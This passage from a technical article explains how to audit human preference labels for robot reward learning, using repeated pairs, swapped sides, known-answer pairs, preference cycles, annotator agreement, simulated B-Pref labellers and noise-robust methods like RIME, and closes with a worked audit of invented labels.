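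| Show it again with the sides swapped | A habit of picking one side | Mistakes that have nothing to do with the side |
| Include pairs with a known answer | Inattention, and any neglected feature or hidden event that the pairs test for | Failures that nobody thought to test for |
| Look for cycles (A over B, B over C, C over A) | Random answers, and criteria that change from pair to pair | One wrong criterion, applied every time |
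| Compare labellers | Individual carelessness, and differences in values | Mistakes that everyone shares |
| Predict held-out labels | Labels with no pattern that the reward model can learn | A wrong pattern |

### What repeated pairs reveal

Suppose a labeller has a settled answer to every pair but gives the opposite one with probability $e$, independently each time. Two answers to the same pair match if both are the settled answer or both are the opposite. The expected consistency $c$ is therefore

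$$c=(1-e)^2+e^2 \qquad\text{so}\qquad e=\frac{1-\sqrt{2c-1}}{2}$$

In the FARPLS study, consistency was 0.79 with the plain screen and 0.89 with FARPLS, which implies error rates of about 12% and 6%.

These are minimum figures, because the formula assumes every pair is equally hard. If a labeller is instead always right on easy pairs and guesses on the rest, a consistency of 0.79 means they guess on 42% of pairs. Half of those guesses are wrong, so the error rate is 21%. The true average error rate should lie between 12% and 21% for the plain screen, and between 6% and 11% for FARPLS.

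The calculation also assumes that people don't remember their first answer. In *RoboInF* (2026), an annotator who marked landmarks in robot recordings repeated some of the work at least 24 hours later, without seeing the original marks. Of the 24 landmarks identified both times, the annotator placed 22 in the same video frame as before. A similar delay would suit preference labels, although people may also change their minds by the next day.

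Ten repeats say very little about one person. The standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{c(1-c)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.79\times 0.21}{10}}\approx 0.13$$

A labeller whose true consistency is 0.79 has a 9% chance of matching on all ten repeats and a 14% chance of matching on six or fewer, so ten repeats are too few to rank one labeller above another. Pooling 210 repeats from 21 similar labellers reduces the standard error to about 0.03, which is low enough to judge the group.

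### Swapped sides, known answers and cycles

A labeller might be unable to tell the recordings apart in 20% of pairs and always pick the left one in those pairs. Their consistency would be 1.0 if the repeats kept the same layout, but 0.80 if the repeats swapped the sides. Swapping the sides in half of the repeats takes no extra labelling time, and a difference in consistency between the two halves suggests that the labeller favours one side.

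Of the checks here, only pairs with a known answer compare labels with independently established facts. The fact might come from a gripper sensor, or from a person who examined the can after the attempt. A team can also create a known difference by replaying the same motion with a second can placed where the arm will hit it. Obvious pairs, such as a working arm against one that never moves, only test whether the labeller is paying attention. Even then, someone who clicks at random on 20% of pairs has a 35% chance of getting all of ten obvious pairs right.

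Cycles need no extra facts. If a labeller's settled order is A, B, C, random errors produce a cycle in two ways. Either the answer to A against C flips and the other two don't, or the other two flip and that one doesn't. The probability is

$$e(1-e)^2+e^2(1-e)=e(1-e)=\frac{1-c}{2}$$

A labeller who changes 21% of repeated answers should therefore produce cycles in about 10% of triples, and a labeller who guesses every time should produce them in 25%. Real labellers should produce somewhat fewer cycles than the formula predicts, because A and C usually differ more from each other than either does from B, so people rarely confuse them.

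A higher rate suggests that the labeller is switching criteria. Suppose someone picks the smoother recording unless the other is at least a second faster:

| Recording | Time | Smoothness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 s | Poor |
| B | 5.8 s | Fair |
| C | 6.6 s | Good |

This person prefers B to A and C to B because the preferred trajectory is smoother each time, but prefers A to C because A is 1.6 seconds faster. No set of returns can fit all three answers. The person will give the same answers every time, so repeating the comparisons won't reveal the problem.

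The check needs pairs that share recordings. A person who judges 105 random pairs drawn from 30 recordings will complete more than 50 triples, but 105 pairs drawn from 1,000 recordings will almost certainly contain none, so a team with a large pool of recordings has to plan some triples in advance.

### Do other people agree?

If two labellers want the same things and each errs on 12% of pairs, they should agree on 79% of pairs, which is also how often each should repeat their own answer when shown a pair again. If they agree on only 65%, the answers they would give without errors must differ on about 24% of pairs, and more careful labelling would not remove that difference.

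*RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a test of whether robots can adapt to individual people, treats differences between participants as differences in preference and measures annotation quality by whether each participant repeats the same answer. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sorts simulated users into groups with similar preferences and gives each group its own policy. Those users labelled single recordings as good or bad, but the same idea applies to pairs. Deleting every label that disagrees with the majority would remove the minority's preferences along with the mistakes.

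People can agree closely about robot recordings. In *RoboFailAtlas* (2026), two people independently reviewed failed attempts and a third examined their differences. The recorded agreement was 92.5%. In *Eval-Actions* (2026), ten experts scored attempts from 1 to 10, and each expert's ranking correlated with the consensus of the other nine at 0.91 on average. People seem to agree much less in their preferences between texts. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) reports an agreement score of 0.25 for these preferences, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

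The robot figures don't show that people would agree as well on which of two attempts they prefer. The experts in *Eval-Actions* also knew whether each attempt had succeeded, which could explain much of their agreement. *VABench* (2026), which has three annotators judge robot attempts on nine criteria, raises a similar concern that annotators may infer their answers from whether the attempt succeeded.

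A preference dataset should store who gave each label, when, and which recording was on the left, because agreement can't be analysed properly without enough detail. *VABench* kept only the number of annotators who gave a positive answer, so nobody can tell whether one of them was unusually strict.

### Predicting labels the model has not seen

A team can fit the reward model to most of the labels and test it on the rest. The test pairs should contain recordings that weren't in the training pairs, because otherwise the model may do well by memorizing which recordings usually win.

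Label errors limit how well a reward model can score on test labels. If 12% of labels are random errors, even a model that predicts every settled answer correctly will match only 88% of the test labels. A score near 50% means the model has learned nothing useful, perhaps because there are too few labels or because it lacks an input that people used to judge the trajectories.

A robot may fail to learn from a reward model that predicts held-out labels accurately. *To Go Far, Go Together* (Kim and Choi, 2026) cites earlier work showing that this accuracy can't distinguish reward models that are easy to train on from those that aren't. A model can rank every pair correctly but give most behaviour such similar rewards that the policy barely improves. Tien and colleagues' itch-scratching robot almost always failed, although its reward model ranked 92.8% of new pairs correctly.

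### A perfect score on the wrong criterion

Five labellers who judge only by which robot finishes first would give the same answer whenever a pair is repeated, even if the recordings switch sides. They would choose a working arm over one that never moves, produce no preference cycles and always agree with each other. A reward model given the finishing times would predict their labels perfectly.

Their consistency is 1.0, which implies an error rate of zero, but a robot trained on their labels will knock over cans to save time. The only check above that would reveal this problem is a known-answer pair that tests for fallen cans. High consistency is therefore only weak evidence that a set of labels is right, although low consistency is good evidence that something is wrong with it.

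### When labels contradict the programmed reward

Simulated tasks usually come with a programmed reward, which seems to offer a way to check human labels. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (June 2026), Yang, Hsu and colleagues compared the two on datasets in which a robot hand turns a pen to a target position. The labels contradicted the reward in 60% of cases in a dataset of human demonstrations and 55% in a dataset of recordings of a policy that imitates them. Yang and colleagues call the labels exceptionally noisy.

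Random error is a poor explanation for labels that contradict the reward in more than half of pairs. Labelling at random would produce a contradiction rate of 50%, and random errors always pull the rate towards 50%. If 12% of the labels were random errors and the observed rate was 60%, the labellers' answers without those errors would contradict the reward in 63% of pairs.

Chance may explain some of the excess of contradictions over agreements. Each dataset has only 100 pairs, so the standard error is about five percentage points. Labels assigned by coin toss would produce 55 or more contradictions fairly often, and 60 or more about 3% of the time. It is safer to conclude that these labels have little to do with the programmed reward than that they oppose it.

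The labellers may have made systematic errors, such as misjudging the pen's angle from a particular camera position. Someone may also have stored the answers in reverse, which would turn 40% into 60%. Anyone can check for this by watching a dozen pairs next to their stored labels.

The labellers may also have used a criterion that the reward leaves out. The pen labels come from *Preference Transformer* (2023), whose researchers judged three-second clips themselves. On other tasks, their answers often differed from those of a program that followed the reward, and they blamed the reward. In one example, the program chose a four-legged robot that was closer to its goal but had flipped over. The instructions were to mark down fallen robots even if they had got further.

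That explanation is harder to assess for the pen task. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) says the labellers were experts with specific criteria, but the instructions printed in *Preference Transformer* cover only walking robots, a maze and a robot arm.

Finally, the reward may count things that people can't see in a short clip or don't care about. In that case the labels could be good, and the reward would be the wrong standard for judging them.

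Sorting the contradictions by the size of the reward gap would help separate labelling errors from gaps in the reward's criteria. Contradictions matter little if they occur mostly where the two returns are nearly equal. If they also occur where one return is much higher, the labellers should watch those pairs again and explain their choices. An explanation like "I misread the angle" indicates an error, but "it was about to drop the pen" points to a criterion that the reward may lack.

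The trained robot's performance doesn't show on its own whether the labels are usable, because it also depends heavily on the training method. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) reports scores of 76 and 75 for policies trained on these labels, where 100 is expert performance. With the same labels, Yang and colleagues' own method scored 70 and 89, and another method they tested scored 4.5 and 14.

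In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained policies on fixed sets of recordings with rewards that were zero everywhere, random, or the negative of the true ones. Many of the policies still performed well. Offline reinforcement learning algorithms avoid actions that lead away from the recorded behaviour, so if the recordings mostly show competent behaviour, staying close to them is often enough. The researchers recommend training on wrong rewards as a comparison. A team using preference labels could shuffle them and train a second policy on the shuffled labels. If the second policy performs as well as the first, the first policy's success is not evidence that the original labels are good.

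### The simulated labellers of B-Pref

Human labels are slow to collect, so researchers often test training methods with simulated labellers that make mistakes. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) introduced a widely used set of these labellers. Each one bases its answers on the true reward but differs from a perfect labeller in one way.

| Labeller | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Random | Follows the Bradley–Terry model, so close pairs often get the wrong answer |
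| Short-sighted | Gives each step 90% of the weight of the step after it |
| Mistaken | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
| Skipping | Gives no answer if both returns are below a threshold |
| Tying | Calls the pair equal if the returns are close |

Lee and colleagues tested two training methods on walking robots and robot arms. Both methods performed fairly well with skipped pairs and ties. On a difficult four-legged walking task, skipped pairs and ties even worked better than perfect answers to every pair. Performance was often worse with the random and mistaken labellers, and label smoothing, a standard technique that makes the training targets less extreme, didn't help.

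Robot researchers still test their methods with simulated labels or artificially added errors. Kim and Choi tested their 2026 method with perfect labels and with "B-Pref noise", Yang and colleagues flipped labels at random, and Taranovic and colleagues mostly used labels from a program with access to the true values.

The repeated pairs in the FARPLS study suggest that an error rate of 10% is plausible, but the pattern of the errors is less realistic. Every B-Pref labeller starts from the full return, so none of them ignores a feature. The mistaken labeller's errors are spread evenly across all kinds of pairs, so with enough labels the right answers outnumber them. The short-sighted labeller does repeat the same mistake, which is to give less weight to earlier events. It counts a can that falls 20 steps before the end 12% as much as one that falls at the last step, whereas a person who never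 looks at the second can will miss its fall whenever it happens.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that none of their simulated labellers might match real behaviour on its own, and suggest combining them. A combination would still leave out errors that labellers share, such as all ignoring the same feature. This is easy to simulate by setting that feature's weight to zero when calculating returns, then using those returns to answer every pair.

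### What noise-robust training can repair

Some training methods try to find bad labels and remove or correct them. RIME, one of the best known, compares each label with the reward model's prediction. It keeps labels that fit the prediction, drops many that don't, and reverses some of those that disagree most. It has worked well when up to 30% of labels were randomly wrong. TREND, a later method, uses three reward models that select apparently clean labels for one another. It has worked with up to 40% of labels wrong, with some help from demonstrations.

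*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) tested RIME on errors that depend on what the recordings show. In simulations of three walking robots, a program mainly mislabeled certain kinds of pairs, such as similar-looking recordings or pairs on which the reward model was uncertain. When 10% of labels were wrong, these errors did more damage than random ones in 83% of comparisons. On a running task with 30% wrong labels, the average return was 473 with random errors and 182 when the errors fell on the pairs with the highest reward-model uncertainty.

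One exception was a walking task where RIME handled errors on pairs with very different motor torques better than it handled random errors, perhaps because the torque-related errors were easy to recognise as a group. Each result averages only five runs, though, and the returns varied a lot. RIME was also often no better than methods that don't try to find bad labels, and on the running task it came first in only 6% of cases.

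The same study shows that the error rate alone doesn't determine whether labels are usable. A small vision-language model mislabeled 46% of pairs in a pole-balancing task, mostly when the two images were almost identical. The policy trained on its labels had a return of −201, compared with −2,237 for a policy trained on labels with the same share of random errors.

It is worse than any of these cases when most labellers miss the same thing, because RIME may then remove the correct labels. Suppose that ten labellers compare the fast, jolting trajectory A with the slower, smooth B from earlier, and only one notices the jolt. Each of the other nine chooses A with probability 0.73, and the attentive labeller chooses it with probability 0.18, so a reward model fitted to all ten predicts A with probability of about 0.68. A label for B then has a loss of 1.1, compared with 0.4 for A. The attentive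 labeller's answers therefore look like mistakes, and dropping or reversing them raises the predicted probability of A further.

These methods can therefore correct scattered errors if the other labels follow the right pattern. If the errors are consistent across labels, the team needs new information, such as a cue, another camera view or a sensor reading.

### An audit of 500 labels

Suppose five people have each given 100 answers about an arm that puts a can on a shelf. (The people and figures are invented.) Each person judged:

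- 65 ordinary pairs that nobody else saw
- all 15 pairs that can be made from six shared recordings, which form 20 triples
- 10 repeats, half of them with the sides swapped
- 5 obvious pairs
- 5 pairs that show the same motion twice, with a second can falling in only one recording

| Measurement | Ada, Ben and Cleo | Dan | Eve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the left-hand video | 151 of 300 | 48 of 100 | 71 of 100 |
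| Repeats that matched | 27 of 30 | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Obvious pairs answered correctly | 15 of 15 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Cycles | 4 of 60 | 1 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Agreement with Ada, Ben and Cleo on shared pairs | 41 of 45 | 29 of 45 | 32 of 45 |
| Held-out labels predicted by a model trained on Ada, Ben and Cleo | 84% | 63% | 70% |
| Chose the recording without the fallen can | 8 of 15 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

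Eve's 71 left-hand answers are enough to exclude her, because someone without a side habit would give that many less than once in 10,000 sessions. Her five matching repeats wouldn't be enough on their own. A team short of labels could keep hers and assume a higher error rate, since they still contain some information. Here it's simpler to discard them and have someone else label her 65 ordinary pairs, which takes about 13 minutes at 12 seconds per pair.

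The other four gave the same answer on 36 of 40 repeats. That implies an error rate between 5% and 10%, although with only 40 repeats the estimate is quite uncertain. Random errors at that consistency would produce cycles in about 5% of triples. These four produced cycles in 5 of 80, so nothing suggests that they switched criteria.

Dan is as consistent as the others but disagrees with them on about a third of the shared pairs. When the team asks why, he says he wants the arm to stay well away from the table's edge. The team keeps his labels because he isn't making mistakes. If the robot will serve people like Dan as well as people like Ada, the team should consider fitting a separate reward model for each group.

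The last row shows the most serious problem. Ada, Ben, Cleo and Dan chose the recording without the fallen can in only 11 of 20 cases, about what they would get by guessing. When a team member pointed out the second can, they chose that recording in 18 of 20. They evidently care about the second can but hadn't been watching it. Another 54 of their labels are for pairs in which a second can falls in only one recording, and all of these need redoing.

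| Labels | Number | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| All of Eve's | 100 | Discard, and have someone else judge the 65 ordinary pairs |
| Obvious and fallen-can pairs from the other four | 40 | Keep out of training and use for testing |
| Other pairs in which a second can falls in only one recording | 54 | Relabel, with a reminder to consider the second can along with everything else |
| Everything else, including Dan's | 306 | Keep |

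With the 65 replacements, the training set has 425 labels. The new labeller needs the same reminder and the same checks.

These measurements don't cover how hard the gripper squeezes, because the videos don't show it and the team had no pairs that tested for it. Someone therefore has to run the trained policy on the real arm, count the fallen cans and inspect the delivered ones for dents. The test should mix in runs of the previous policy and of one trained on shuffled labels, and the person inspecting the cans shouldn't know which policy produced which run. About 80 runs of each policy give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 60% and 80%.

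Ada, Ben, Cleo and Dan should also watch pairs of these runs, without knowing which policy is which, and say which robot they would rather have. *Preference Transformer* compared its policies this way, although its own authors were the judges and skipped pairs in which both robots had failed equally. For the arm, the team should record how often both robots fail equally, because a robot can win most of its comparisons and still drop too many cans.
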